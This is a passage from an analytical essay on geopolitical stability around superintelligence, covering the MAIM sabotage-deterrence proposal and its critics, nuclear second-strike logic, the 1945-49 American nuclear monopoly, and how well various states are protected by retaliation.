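They model the choice as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better to hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. That threshold would rise to 50 percent if racing alone were worth 9, and if it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*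 starts from that last case, a prisoner's dilemma, in which the two states would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other.

Hendrycks and colleagues think mutual sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, and might go as far as missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are hard to protect. To make the standoff safer, they recommend clear warnings about how each side would respond, data centres far from cities, and inspections.

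Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three parts and gives a rough probability for each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

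Together these give a chance of about 25 percent. Even if all three parts hold, the result might be only a short delay, followed by a secret attempt to break out of the standoff.

If nuclear retaliation is as strong a deterrent as Winter-Levy and Lalwani think, it weakens MAIM in two ways. A nuclear-armed state that trusts its own arsenal has less reason to fear a rival's superintelligence, and it would risk retaliation if it bombed the rival's data centres. Katzke and Futerman reply that an attacker might hope to keep the war limited. The risk of retaliation makes cyberattacks the most likely form of sabotage, but a state can repair the damage, so they would probably delay a project rather than end it.

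Governments would also have no obvious moment to act, because AI improves a little every month, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. A critique in AI Frontiers' *Peace & Security* section adds that they may struggle to observe a rival's progress at all. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND criticise MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply in AI Frontiers, quotes their objection that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", and answers that sabotage would be self-defence, because a bid for dominance can itself be an act of war. Each government would judge for itself when a rival's research had become such a bid, and a wrong judgement could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

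Past decisions about preventive attacks are somewhat reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it became too strong, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States did attack Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

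Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, verified by inspections. Other critics of MAIM want to make losing the race less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the measures that stabilized the Cold War and propose making the United States resilient enough to avoid an all-out race. These proposals fit the logic of second strikes, since a state that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to use force to prevent it.

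Measures that protect an arsenal can also be dangerous. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might let more officers order a launch, or have machines launch automatically. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry particularly about India and Pakistan, which have less money and experience for managing such risks. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war rose from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the risk over 20 years would rise from 2 to 18 percent. Horowitz (2026) expects states to use AI in these dangerous ways less often when they are confident that their weapons would survive an attack. Exaggerating AI's threat to nuclear deterrence could therefore cause harm by encouraging states to adopt these measures.

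### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union. This period is the closest thing to a test of whether overwhelming capability leads to conquest. Winter-Levy says American leaders doubted the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and did not want another war or a reputation as aggressors.

The United States also won fewer concessions from its nuclear monopoly than one might expect. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Its spies had obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

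Restraint was only part of the reason. The United States had few bombs and no long-range missiles, so it could have done terrible damage but could not have been sure of winning quickly. The Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response. American intelligence also thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953, so leaders believed they had more time than they did. The episode is good evidence that a monopoly on a powerful weapon does not automatically bring domination, but weak evidence about what a government would do with a decisive advantage.

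A government with superhuman AI might also have less deadly options than atomic bombs, whose use meant killing huge numbers of civilians. Pimpale argues that more accurate weapons could cut deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection. Cyberattacks might kill even fewer people. The decision to attack also might not rest with an elected government that had to justify it to voters.

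### Which states retaliation protects

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but their protection varies widely. The United States, Russia and China are the best protected. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that even a large American lead would probably not be enough to disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. It reaches this conclusion less confidently for Russia, which has far more warheads but little ability to compete in AI.

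Britain and France have fewer submarines, and Britain has no other nuclear forces. Britain always keeps at least one submarine on patrol, but when only one is at sea, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of finding it would be much more likely to find the whole force at sea than if there were ten. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have smaller arsenals than Russia or the United States, and some of them depend heavily on larger powers. China, for example, supplies much of North Korea's fuel and food, so it can influence North Korea without threatening force.

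More than 180 states have no nuclear weapons. Some, such as Germany and Japan, have an ally that promises to retaliate on their behalf, but the ally would risk its own cities by keeping that promise. The rest would have to rely on conventional defence, the difficulty of governing a hostile population, or the leader's restraint. Both groups include some of the places that matter most to AI. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, belongs to NATO. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, has neither nuclear weapons nor a treaty that obliges the United States to defend it.
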